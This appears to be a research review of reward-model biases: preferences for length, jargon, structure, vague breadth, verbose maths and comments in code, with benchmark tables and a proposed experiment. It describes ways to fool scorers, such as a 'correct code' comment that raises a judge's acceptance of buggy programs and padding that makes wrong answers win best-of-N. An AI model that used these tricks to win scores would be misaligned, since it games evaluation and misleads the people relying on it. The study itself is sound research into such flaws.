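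People also disagreed with one another. The reported agreement rate for length was 71.9%, where a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so the vote was unanimous on only 14 of the 89 pairs. Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous a quarter of the time, or on about 22 pairs. This comparison is rough because people could also choose a tie, which makes unanimity somewhat rarer. With so many narrow majorities, some of the recorded disagreement between models and people must be noise in the human votes.

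A preference for longer versions in 60.1% of pairs doesn't necessarily contradict the small length effects that Reber and colleagues found. The studies used different reward models and questions, and they measured different things. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the longer version scores higher, regardless of the margin. If a reward model gives the longer version 0.1 points more in six pairs and 0.5 points less in four, the skew rate is 60%, but the average effect of length is −0.14 points. The skew rate is informative for best-of-N sampling, which depends on which answer scores highest. Reinforcement learning also depends on the margins, which the skew rate doesn't measure.

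### What changed in the verbose versions

GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else. In the sample pair about exercise, the longer version also added facts and jargon. It uses 41 words in one sentence, compared with ten in the short version, and replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification".

That makes the human preference hard to interpret. In the study's separate test of jargon, people chose the more technical version in only 20.9% of pairs. Someone who rejected the longer account of exercise may have disliked the phrasing but still wanted the extra facts. A reward model's score may likewise reflect the technical vocabulary. If most of the 89 pairs resemble the sample, the 60.1% figure is a total effect of longer rewriting and cannot be split into length bias and coverage bias.

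A more recent project, *RewardExplainer* (2026), adds a check on substance. To make training data that would correct reward-model biases, it used GPT-4o to insert a bias into the rejected answer of a preference pair while changing as little as possible. A judge then compared this rewrite with the preferred answer, in random order. The project kept the pair only if the bias was present in the rewrite alone and the preferred answer was still better in substance. This would exclude a "verbose" rewrite that had become the more useful answer. But each pair contains two different answers, so the gap between their scores also reflects differences that existed before the rewriting. The check also depends on what the judge counts as substance.

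### Breadth without depth

The vagueness test comes closest to measuring whether reward models favour an answer that mentions more things. Bharadwaj and colleagues define vagueness as making many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. They used 78 human-written questions about natural language processing and generated 22 similar ones. GPT-4o first rewrote each answer as a comprehensive-sounding overview that touched briefly on a wider range of topics. It then rewrote the overview to focus on the most relevant topic in greater depth, at roughly the same length.

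The reward models chose the vague version in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in more than half. A preference for length can't easily explain this, because the instructions specified similar lengths. The models may have scored answers higher for mentioning more topics, even when the answers included little information about them.

Formatting is another possible explanation. One question asked how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific answer was continuous prose that named language models such as BERT and discussed what they could do. The vague answer was a series of labelled points on data, technology, evaluation, applications, challenges and future directions. In the study's test of structure, reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, so the labels alone could have won the comparison. People liked structure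 about as much as the models did, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of those pairs. (The appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be, probably a copying error.)

The specific answers may also have contained more mistakes, because a sentence that names a model and describes its abilities can be wrong in more ways than one about "diverse applications". The researchers did not report fact-checking each version, so a reward model may sometimes have scored the vague answer higher because the specific one contained an error. The human judgements are also less independent here than they were for length. The questions required specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers, who knew what the study was testing, judged the pairs. They were unanimous on 56 of 98 pairs, far more often than the recruited participants were on length.

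Even without these complications, vagueness differs from coverage bias, which was defined for correct answers that gain content, because the vague version gains topics but loses detail. A reward model could score it higher because the model rewards breadth or because it gives little weight to depth. Only the first explanation would predict a higher score for an answer that adds a section and keeps everything else. The distinction also matters for code. An answer about the average-rating function could mention empty lists, performance and documentation without dealing with any of them, whereas the two extra lines in version (d) handle the empty list.

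### Traces of the preferences in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 preference pairs from the Skywork data. When only one response in a pair had a list-like structure, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

They also calculated how strongly the difference in an attribute between two responses correlated with which one was chosen. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation across the five attributes was +0.36 for reward-model choices and −0.12 for human choices. These averages hide large differences between attributes, since people favoured structure but usually rejected jargon and extra length. Still, the opposite signs support the view that the models relied on these attributes more than people did.

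The training data does not obviously explain the reward models' preferences on length and vagueness. Each feature's correlation with the recorded preferences in the 2,500 training pairs was about the same as its correlation with human choices on the rewritten pairs, where the majority usually chose the shorter answer. This suggests that the training labels did not favour longer answers overall, yet the trained models did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify subtle patterns in the data. The preferences could also come from the language model each reward model was built from, or from content that often accompanies length. The analysis cannot distinguish between these explanations.

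The Skywork collection includes OffsetBias, a dataset NCSOFT created to counter biases such as length, but the four models still chose the longer rewrite more often than people did. Further training on pairs in which the biased version is the rejected response reduced that preference.

These results are for an older generation of reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced successors to two of the four. On the hard comparisons in one benchmark, the older 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 49.3, while a new model of the same size and base scored 86.5. These scores don't measure whether the newer model still rates a correct answer higher when it has an extra section, though its improvement on hard comparisons may come with less reliance on length or breadth.

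## Lengthening answers whose correctness can be checked

*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on maths questions, where correctness is easier to check than in prose. When the correct solutions were longer, one older model preferred them far more often, and the four newer models preferred them less often.

### The grade-school mathematics test

The questions came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, attempt each question 100 times. They checked the results and picked one incorrect solution and one correct solution per question. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words and the correct ones 171. They then told the same model to make each correct solution much more verbose by adding explanation, context and detail on each step, which raised the average to 477 words.

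The test measures how often a reward model scores the correct solution above the incorrect one, first with the concise version and then with the verbose one.

| Reward model | Prefers concise correct solution | Prefers verbose correct solution | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
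| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The OpenAssistant project released the DeBERTa model in 2023. The three Skywork models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and AllenAI's model comes from the team behind RewardBench 2.

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise, but reached 83.7% when it was verbose. Both versions were supposed to have the same result, so the higher figure can't come from identifying the correct result. DeBERTa would probably also score a verbose wrong solution above a concise correct one, but the test included no verbose wrong solutions.

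The newer models could usually identify the correct solution, but extra explanation made them worse at it. Both versions of the correct solution were compared with the same incorrect one, so AllenAI's drop of 25 points means that on at least a quarter of the questions, the concise version scored above the incorrect solution and the verbose version did not. Like the skew rate, these percentages do not measure the average change in score.

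### Overcorrection as an explanation

The developers of the newer models curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and the researchers suggest that the models may have learned to penalise it instead.

Training clearly matters, since Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B both start from Llama 3.1 8B but dropped by 7.5 and 25 points respectively. The starting model may matter too, since the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models share a training pipeline but dropped by 7.5 and 13.9 points. Nobody trained the same model with and without the curated data, so the experiment does not show that curation caused the penalty. DeBERTa is a weak comparison because it also differs from the others in architecture and age.

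The newer models don't penalise length everywhere either. The same paper reports how their scores correlate with length in unedited answers. The first column below pools answers to many prompts from RewardBench 2. For the other two, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and the researchers calculated the correlation for each prompt, then averaged the results.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2, pooled | AlpacaEval, within prompt | GSM8K, within question |
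|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |

(The first column uses rank correlations and the others Pearson correlations, so only their signs and rough sizes are comparable.)

On ordinary GSM8K answers, the newer models' scores were almost unrelated to length. Perhaps the penalty appears only when a solution is far longer than the question needs, or longer ordinary answers were more often correct, which would hide a penalty. Either way, the reversal in the maths test was a response to one kind of rewriting, and these models can still favour longer answers elsewhere.

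### Possible errors in the verbose solutions

The paper describes checking the original solutions but not the verbose rewrites. A small model may well make an arithmetic mistake when it expands a solution to almost three times its length. If so, a reward model would be right to score the rewrite lower, but the test would count the lower score as a penalty on verbosity.

If extra length had no effect, faulty rewrites alone would have to explain the drops in accuracy. Assuming they are spread evenly over the questions and lose every comparison with the incorrect solution, 10% of the rewrites would have to be faulty to lower Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy from 75.2% to the observed 67.7%. The figure is 16% for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 31% for AllenAI. If faulty rewrites instead won half of their comparisons, as one wrong answer against another might, the figures would be 30%, 40% and 80%.

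All the reward models scored the same rewrites, so the error rate in the rewrites is the same for every row. The rewriting model was given a correct solution and told to keep the answer, so an error rate of 31% is hard to believe. Rewriting errors could therefore explain much of the smallest drop, but probably not AllenAI's. Running the original answer check on the rewrites would largely settle how much these errors contributed.

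Other side effects are harder to rule out. The instruction, as printed, includes the solution but not the question, so the rewriting model had to guess what extra context was relevant. Only the long version was rewritten, and Reber and colleagues showed in their work on RATE that comparing a rewritten response with an original is misleading. There was also no padded version, so the changes in the first table are total effects, which combine the effect of the added content with that of length itself.

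### RM-Bench

An earlier benchmark, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), does include verbose wrong answers. It has a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt, each written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

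In the three "normal" comparisons, the two responses have the same style. In the three "easy" ones, the correct response has the fuller style, and in the three "hard" ones, the incorrect response does. A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate in all three conditions.

The benchmark covers chat, maths, code and safety. For maths and code, GPT-4o answered each prompt several times, and the researchers used known answers or unit tests to pick one correct and one incorrect response. For chat, they got GPT-4o to insert a factual error into a correct response, and human annotators checked both versions. The safety prompts include harmful requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

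The reward model with the highest overall score was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a predecessor of the Skywork models in the maths test.

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Maths | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Safety, should answer | 96.4% | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| Safety, should refuse | 98.9% | 98.8% | 97.2% |

In the hard maths comparisons, the wrong solution in the fuller style scored higher than the correct one more than 70% of the time. Style mattered much less in the safety prompts, where the responses differ starkly because one refuses and the other complies. A bonus for fuller answers does the most damage when the reward model can barely detect the error.

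An example from the paper shows the same pattern. A reward model named URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a one-sentence answer that correctly said Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66. Given these three answers, best-of-N sampling would pick the longest answer, even though it is wrong.

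These scores date from October 2024, and reward models have improved considerably on hard comparisons since then. Newer chat scores may also be based on a different set of prompts. *AdaJudge* (2026), a reward modelling paper that uses the benchmark, gives a total of about 1,330 prompts, which implies 129 for chat. The 2024 chat percentages fit the 183 prompts in the original text. For example, 33.88% is 186 out of 549 comparisons, three for each prompt.

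### Opposite preferences in chat and maths

RM-Bench's results can also be used to estimate directly how often a reward model scores the fuller response higher. The easy and hard conditions contain equal numbers of comparisons, and the fuller response is correct in the easy condition and incorrect in the hard one, so it is correct in half of all comparisons. Its overall win rate is the average of the easy accuracy and 100% minus the hard accuracy. A reward model that ignored style would score the fuller response higher 50% of the time.

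| Reward model | Chat | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% | 73% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 87% | 70% | 68% |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77% | 62% | 76% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 84% | 49% | 70% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, trained on the Nectar dataset | 79% | 34% | 44% |

In 2024, the Tülu model already favoured plainer responses in maths, even though it strongly favoured fuller ones in chat. Its normal accuracy was about 48% in both domains, so it couldn't distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones in either and seems to have scored them mainly on style. AllenAI's newer model might likewise penalise long solutions to simple sums but still reward an extra section in an answer about history.

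OffsetBias-RM's 77% in chat is surprising, because Reber and colleagues found that it no longer had FsfairX's length bias. But two of RM-Bench's three style contrasts involve Markdown, which Reber and colleagues did not study, and its fuller chat responses also contain far more information. Correct chat responses average 40 tokens in the concise style and 423 in the Markdown style, so the concise ones have to leave out most of the facts. Much of the preference could therefore be for content and formatting, which the benchmark does not separate.

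Even the plain and formatted versions differ in content as well as formatting, although GPT-4o was supposed to remove only the Markdown. In the printed answer about Schrödinger's cat, the formatted version explains the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter and the poison, while the plain version mentions none of them. In maths, the correct plain solutions average 500 tokens and the formatted ones 720.

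Liu and colleagues also examined Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model that scores correctness and verbosity separately. Ideally, lengthening a response would raise only its verbosity score. But in maths and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong responses overlapped heavily, which limits how much a separate verbosity score can help.

Another comparison covered four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, and the policies trained with them. Reward models with higher hard accuracy in chat produced policies whose benchmark results depended less on length and formatting. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests that a policy can learn its reward model's preference for fuller responses.

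### Which version was the rewrite

The two tests appear to conflict, since most reward models in RM-Bench favoured the fuller maths solution, while the newer models in the GSM8K test did worse with it. However, the tests used different models and different questions. RM-Bench took its maths from MATH, a set of competition problems, where written-out working may be more useful than in GSM8K's grade-school arithmetic.

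The tests also differed in which version was the rewrite. In the GSM8K test, the concise solution was the original and the verbose one was a rewrite. In RM-Bench, the formatted response was the original, and GPT-4o made the plain and concise versions from it. Most models tended to favour the original in both tests. If rewriting usually makes a response slightly worse, by losing a step or adding an irrelevant one, this would look like a penalty on length in the GSM8K test and a bonus for length in RM-Bench.

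RM-Bench has the same gap in its checks as the GSM8K test. It describes verifying the original responses but not the shortened ones. A shortened response that loses the final answer deserves a lower score, but such responses would lower the hard accuracy and raise the easy accuracy just as a preference for fuller style would.

Damage from rewriting can't fully explain these results, because DeBERTa strongly preferred solutions that were rewrites, and the Tülu model preferred the plainer maths solutions, which were also rewrites. But there are no published scores for the same reward model on both tests, so it is unclear how much of the apparent reversal comes from newer training data and how much from the choice of which version to rewrite. Rewriting both versions with the same language model, as RATE does, would help to separate these explanations.

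### A true fact added to "Rome"

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) provides a much smaller example that doesn't involve rewriting. Nikulkov trained reward models to give a meaningful score after every token. Ordinary reward models are trained only on the score at the end of a response, and their earlier scores are mostly noise. In the new models, each intermediate score estimates the final score from the text so far.

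Nikulkov asked for the capital of Italy and scored five short responses with a model built on Qwen3-32B. "Rome" received the highest final score. When the response continued with "also known as The Eternal City", the score fell and then partly recovered. Two continuations that made the answer wrong, "Rome, GA" and "The City of Love", also lowered it.

Nikulkov attributes the recovery to the absence of errors in the finished phrase. That would also explain the initial fall, since any continuation could introduce an error. But this risk has passed by the end of the phrase, and the response with the true fact still scored below the bare answer. The remaining gap may reflect a preference for directness, which would fit the lower final score for "It is Rome".

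The model learned from preference pairs published by Skywork, which also published the data used to train Bharadwaj and colleagues' four models. Those four models usually favoured the longer answer to open questions. The question about Italy needs only a one-word answer, so a lower score for adding a nickname may be sensible. This result covers one question and one model, and the paper shows the scores only as curves.

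### Added explanation and added deliverables

An explanation of a sum is about the answer the user asked for. If a reward model scores the explanation lower, that is probably because the reader did not need it or because it contains a mistake. A higher score may mean that the model treats the visible working as evidence that the answer is right. These reasons do not carry over directly to a deliverable that does something new.

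Suppose a GSM8K question asks what six notebooks cost. The verbose solution explains the multiplication at greater length. An added deliverable would be something like a price table for other quantities or a spreadsheet for future orders. The original answer key can't be used to check whether these additions are correct, and either might impress a reader who would skip a longer explanation. A reward model could give a lower score for the longer explanation and a higher one for the spreadsheet, or do the opposite.

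The code in RM-Bench does not fill this gap. The printed example uses a prompt for a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer. All three versions of the correct response use essentially the same method, and the fuller ones add a description of the steps or comments in the code. These additions resemble the repeated explanation in (b) or the docstring in (c) for the ratings function, and none is a new feature comparable to the command-line tool in (e).

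## Adding comments, functions and features to code

Correctness is easier to hold fixed in code than in prose. A script can insert a comment without altering the program, and rerunning the tests shows whether the program still behaves as before. Weon and Kang (2026) used this approach in *When Residualization Helps an Audit* to measure how a trained reward model's score changes when a function gains comments and a docstring.

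### Correct and buggy programs, with and without comments

Weon and Kang took problems from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and made four versions of the solution to each. The first was the benchmark's own correct solution. For the second, they introduced a bug by changing a single element, such as swapping a plus for a minus or adding 1 to a number, and checked that the result failed the tests. They made the other two by adding a docstring and comments to both programs from a fixed template, and ran the tests on these too. They dropped 145 problems for which no single change produced a failing program, along with two others, leaving 353.

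The audit didn't use a language model to rewrite code, so it avoids most of the side effects that complicate studies of rewritten prose. But the tool that inserted the bugs also reformatted the code, which at first made the buggy programs look slightly different from the correct ones. Weon and Kang fixed this by passing every program through the same reformatting step, much as RATE rewrites both versions of an answer.

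The reward model was a small 2023 model that the OpenAssistant project built on DeBERTa-v3-base. One of the problems is to cube each number in a list. The correct solution does this, but the buggy one raises each number to the fourth power.

| Version | Passes the tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, terse | Yes | −0.984 |
| Correct, commented | Yes | −0.893 |
| Buggy, terse | No | −1.131 |
| Buggy, commented | No | −0.955 |

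The docstring and comments lengthen the correct solution, which computes cubes, from 91 characters to 361 and raise its score by 0.091 points. They raise the score of the buggy solution, which computes fourth powers, by 0.176 points. Without comments, the buggy solution scores 0.147 lower than the correct one. With comments, it scores 0.029 higher than the uncommented correct solution, and best-of-N sampling would choose it over that solution.

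### Average effects across 353 problems

The comments and docstring raised the score by an average of 0.083 points on correct code (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.157) and by 0.154 on buggy code. A bug lowered the score by 0.158 points in terse code but by only 0.087 in commented code, so the reward model distinguished less sharply between working and broken programs when they had comments. Perhaps it treats a description of what the code should do as evidence that the code does it. On buggy code the docstring can be false, for example if it describes cubes and the code computes fourth powers, but unit tests don't check docstrings.

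On average, adding comments to a buggy program raises its score by about as much as the bug lowers it. The terse correct program scored higher than the commented buggy one on only 50.7% of problems, close to chance.

Moving the comments to the correct program raised its win rate to 61.5%, still below the 75.2% it had when both programs had the same format. If comments simply raised a program's score, putting them on the correct program should have pushed its win rate above 75.2%.

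This is probably because the effect of comments varies widely between problems. The confidence interval around 0.083 implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, more than eight times the average effect. The corresponding figure for a bug in terse code is less than 0.3. If the effects of comments are roughly normally distributed, comments lowered the scores of about 45% of the correct programs. When only one of two programs has comments, they often affect its score more than the bug does, whether they raise or lower it.

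### Changing the comments, the model or the benchmark

Weon and Kang tried other ways of adding comments. The table gives the average change in the same reward model's score on correct code.

| Addition to the correct program | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Docstring, comments in the code and a closing comment line (the main test) | +0.083 |
| One bare comment line below the function's first line | −0.227 |
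| Comment above the function, docstring listing arguments and return value, comment before the return | −0.159 |
| Comment at the end of every statement, no docstring | −1.150 |
| Docstring at the top of the file and extra blank lines, no comments | −0.340 |

Only one of the five additions raised the score. The addition in the third row and the main test produce code of almost the same length, about 470 characters and 17 lines, each with a docstring and two comments. Their effects still differ by 0.242 points, so neither length nor the amount of documentation explains the difference well. The reward model seems to respond to the wording or layout of the comments, which would be why correcting its scores for length alone did not remove the effect.

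The audit has no padded versions, so these are all total effects. The 0.083 figure is the effect of one template rather than a general bonus for documentation.

Whether comments raise or lower the score also depends on the reward model. When Weon and Kang rescored the same programs with a larger OpenAssistant model, DeBERTa-v3-large-v2, the comments and docstring from the main test lowered the score by 0.335 points on correct code and 0.245 on buggy code. The commented correct program now outscored the terse buggy one only 46.2% of the time. Both models come from the same project and family, so one reward model's preference for comments is weak evidence about the next model from the same developer.

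On HumanEval, the other benchmark in the audit, the comments and docstring raised the smaller model's scores by 1.24 points across 146 problems, while a bug in terse code lowered them by only 0.039. The commented buggy program outscored the terse correct one 98.6% of the time. One possible reason is that HumanEval presents each problem as an unfinished function with a docstring, so a solution without one may look incomplete. A developer who tested this reward model only on MBPP would have greatly underestimated how much comments can affect its scores.

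Newer systems may be less sensitive to comments. Weon and Kang gave the MBPP programs to three LLM judges, including Claude Opus 5, and all three identified the correct programs much more reliably than the reward model. Formatting features explained 28% of the variation in the smaller reward model's scores but none in the judges' scores. However, that measure can miss real effects when scores differ far more between problems. It was only 2.3% for the larger DeBERTa model, even though comments changed the score of a typical correct program by a third of a point. The judges are also not trained reward models, so their results don't show how a current reward model would score the same edits.

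None of these edits changes what the program does, so a reward model's scores for them are weak evidence of how it would score an extra feature.

### Functions that are never called

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on added code. Six LLM judges had to decide, without running a program, whether it solved a given problem. The programs were human submissions to AtCoder, a programming contest site. For each of five programming languages, Moon and colleagues chose 200 problems, with one correct and one incorrect submission per problem, and removed all comments.

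They then inserted a dummy function at the top of each program, taken from a correct solution to another problem. Nothing in the program called it, so the output stayed the same. In Python, the dummy functions averaged 220 characters and the original programs averaged 346.

The table shows how often four of the judges accepted a Python program as correct, before and after the insertion.

| Judge | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
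|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 77.7% | 36.9% → 32.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 81.6% | 36.5% → 43.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 60.7% | 19.3% → 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% → 44.4% | 16.5% → 17.2% |

Adding one dummy function changed accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points across all judges and languages, with no consistent direction. GPT-4o became stricter, Gemini became more lenient, and the other two judges mainly accepted fewer correct programs. Moon and colleagues suggest that the extra length may make a program look more thorough while the unexplained function makes it look less coherent, and that these effects may cancel out.

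Adding more functions had a clearer effect, at least on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only judge in this part of the study. Adding eight dummy functions that did nothing lengthened the average correct Python program from 327 to 1,938 characters. Gemini then accepted 89.3% of the correct programs, up from 79.7%, and 53.4% of the incorrect ones, up from 36.5%.

Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of extra functions from that of extra length. Programs with two dummy functions were only slightly longer than those with one (579 characters compared with 558 for correct programs). Adding the second function barely changed how often Gemini accepted correct programs and slightly reduced how often it accepted incorrect ones, from 43.2% to 39.7%. These results fit an effect of length better than an effect of the number of functions, but the evidence is weak because, with only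 200 programs of each kind, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

The claims in added text can matter far more than its length. When Moon and colleagues put a comment containing "correct code" at the top of incorrect Python programs, Llama 3.1 70B accepted 41.9% of them, up from 16.5%. Adding a dummy function of about 220 characters raised that share by less than a percentage point. Comments in an extra feature could have the same effect if they praise the code, whether or not the feature itself raises the score.

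Asking the judge to write test cases before giving its verdict did not remove the effect of dummy functions. Under that prompt, adding one dummy function raised Gemini's acceptance of incorrect programs from 30.3% to 35.4%.

Even a judge that ignored dummy functions might favour version (e), because its command-line tool has some connection to the request.

### What benchmarks for code reward models measure

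The main benchmarks for code reward models do not specifically test whether the models prefer programs with unrequested features. A benchmark could test this by including pairs in which the better program does less.

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) assembled about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages and tested more than 40 existing reward models on them. They measured how often each model scored the preferred program in a pair higher. The pairs cover functional correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability. None of these criteria is about functionality the user didn't ask for.

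Readability and maintainability come closest, since unneeded code is harder to maintain. Most of these pairs come from GitHub commits and consist of a file before and after a developer's change. Paul and colleagues used several language models to discard commits with more than one purpose. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also excludes commits that fix a bug and add a feature. A language model then wrote instructions to fit the remaining changes, so the code is unlikely to contain much that the instructions don't cover.

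The benchmark results still suggest that a reward model can be good at finding bugs without being good at judging which working program is easier to maintain.

| Reward model | Functional correctness | Readability and maintainability |
|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias-RM | 79.8% | 63.9% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 81.0% | 67.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3% | 75.1% |
| Themis-RM-8B, trained on correctness preferences only | 90.3% | 62.3% |
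| Themis-RM-8B, full training | 91.8% | 86.1% |

The last two rows are the most informative because the models share a starting point and most of their training method. Training on correctness preferences alone produced a model that was right about bugs 90% of the time but not much better than chance on maintainability. Adding preferences about other qualities raised accuracy on maintainability by 24 points. Some of this gain may reflect familiarity with the type of data, since Paul and colleagues collected the training and test commits in much the same way, although from different repositories. Either way, a model that reliably ranks correct code above buggy code may have learned nothing about whether an unrequested tool belongs in the answer.

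Paul and colleagues also used an adversarial test called Aletheia-Adv, which alters correct and incorrect programs with tricks that can fool a scorer. On its Python pairs, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B preferred the correct program 57.7% of the time, and the largest Themis model did so 83.0% of the time. The test measures whether a trick can hide an error, but it doesn't compare two correct programs when one has more features.

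Another benchmark, BigCodeReward, might even favour a scorer that gives higher scores for additions. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the benchmark and describes a website where people make a coding request, run the programs that two language models write, and vote for the one they prefer. BigCodeReward measures how often a scorer agrees with about 4,700 of these votes. Zhuo and colleagues call the scorers reward models, but all those they tested are LLM judges. The best matched 66.2% of the votes when given the programs' output as well as their code.

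The votes don't hold correctness fixed, and they can reflect anything the voter liked. Suppose someone asks for a web page that shows average ratings, and one of the two pages also has buttons for sorting and export. Voters won't have to maintain those buttons. If they often reward such extras, a judge that also scores extras higher will agree with them more often and rank higher on the benchmark.

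### Testing a working feature

No published study appears to have added working, unrequested features to correct code and rescored the result with a trained reward model. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of techniques for improving the quality of code from language models. It names the length bias of reward models as a plausible cause of verbose code but notes that research on this bias did not examine code quality directly. Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any aspect of quality other than the one they set out to improve, so few researchers would have noticed an unwanted feature by accident. Kadam was not looking for this experiment, however, and could have missed it.

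A researcher could run the experiment without much difficulty by taking several hundred problems with correct solutions, as Weon and Kang did, and writing the same five versions of each solution as for the ratings function. Version (a) is the starting point and (b) is already padding. The other three each need a padded counterpart of the same length and kind, because a reward model may treat 300 characters of code differently from 300 characters of comments.

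| Addition to (a) | Padding of the same length | What a good reward model would do |
|---|---|---|
| (c) Docstring | Docstring that only restates the code line by line | Give a small bonus if the project documents its functions |
| (d) Handling of empty lists | Two lines that set a variable nothing uses | Give a clear bonus |
| (e) Command-line tool | Uncalled function from an unrelated program | Give no bonus unless the user wants a tool |

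Version (d) also tests whether the reward model scores useful additions higher. If handling an empty list doesn't raise the score, a low score for the tool isn't evidence that the model can distinguish useful code from unnecessary code, since it may not reward useful code of any kind.

The request should vary as well. One prompt could request the function without mentioning a command-line tool, a second could request both, and a third could request the function and nothing else. Suppose the coverage effect of the tool is 0.9 points when the user requests it, 0.5 when the prompt doesn't mention it and 0.4 when the prompt rules it out. The effect then depends somewhat on the request, but the reward model still adds 0.4 points for something the user has said they don't want. A bonus could be reasonable when the prompt doesn't mention the tool, because the user might want it, but not when the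 prompt rules it out.

The tool needs its own tests, covering a missing file, an empty file and each option. To find out whether the tool can outweigh an error, the researcher could insert a bug into the averaging function and compare the buggy program with the tool to the correct program without it. Weon and Kang's main test made the same comparison with comments, and the buggy programs with comments almost tied with the correct programs without them.

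The researcher would need several tools for each problem, written in different styles, because different versions of the same addition can have different effects. The audit's five ways of adding comments had effects from −1.150 to +0.083, so a study that tried only one of them would have reached the wrong conclusion about the rest. The tool's comments should stay neutral and also appear in the padded version, because two words of self-praise strongly affected Llama.

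The number of problems needed depends on how much the effect varies between them. If it varies as much as the effect of comments did, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, about 385 problems would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1 points. A tool is a much larger addition than a docstring, so its effect might vary more. Doubling the standard deviation would require about 1,540 problems. That is still a modest number for a reward model to score, though writing and testing the tools would take longer.

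The same design could apply to coding agents, which edit whole projects and can leave behind new files. The researcher would start with a patch that fixes a reported bug and passes the project's tests, then add a file of further tests, a helper script or a document summarising the change, rescoring the patch after each addition. The new tests are the hardest to classify, because many projects require them with every fix and others would consider them clutter.

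To decide which bonuses are mistakes, the researcher would also need people to judge the same versions. Asking them which answer they prefer at first sight would repeat the weakness of BigCodeReward's votes. It would be better to ask experienced developers whether they would keep the addition or request its removal in a code review, since they would then have to consider who will maintain it.

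## Searching reward models for preferences nobody specified

Every experiment described so far tested a property that a researcher had chosen in advance, such as length, jargon or the presence of a docstring. A reward model might also give higher scores for an addition nobody thought to test, such as a closing list of next steps. A label like "verbosity" also covers padding, examples and caveats, and a reward model may score some of these higher and others lower.

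Averages over mixed prompts can also hide effects. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found that adding list formatting changed a reward model's score by only 0.02 points on average across a broad mix of prompts, but raised it by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. The model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, apparently the one listed as Skywork-Llama-8B in the grade-school maths test. In their main experiment, language models searched this reward model for preferences that no researcher had specified.

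### How the search works

Wang and colleagues count an attribute A as a bias if the reward model favours it (R(A) > 0) and a judge doesn't (J(A) < 0.5). R(A) is A's average effect on the reward model's score, measured on pairs of responses that should differ only in A. J(A) is the share of those pairs in which the judge prefers the response with A, counting a tie as half. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stands in for people.

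The search covers 20 hand-written topics, from Python debugging to conspiracy theories. Language models write user prompts for each topic, and six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer them. Another language model, the proposer, reads several answers to one prompt, sorted by reward, and suggests features that might explain the ranking. Wang and colleagues reversed the scores it saw, so that the highest-scoring answers appeared worst and the proposer would look for flaws. They did not tell it that it was looking for biases.

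GPT-5 mini edits answers to add each proposed attribute, with instructions to change as little as possible and keep the length, style and tone about the same. The reward model and the judge then assess the edited answers. The search keeps the attributes with the best combinations of high R(A) and low J(A), a language model writes four variations on each, and the cycle repeats. Over five rounds, the search tries 320 attributes for each topic.

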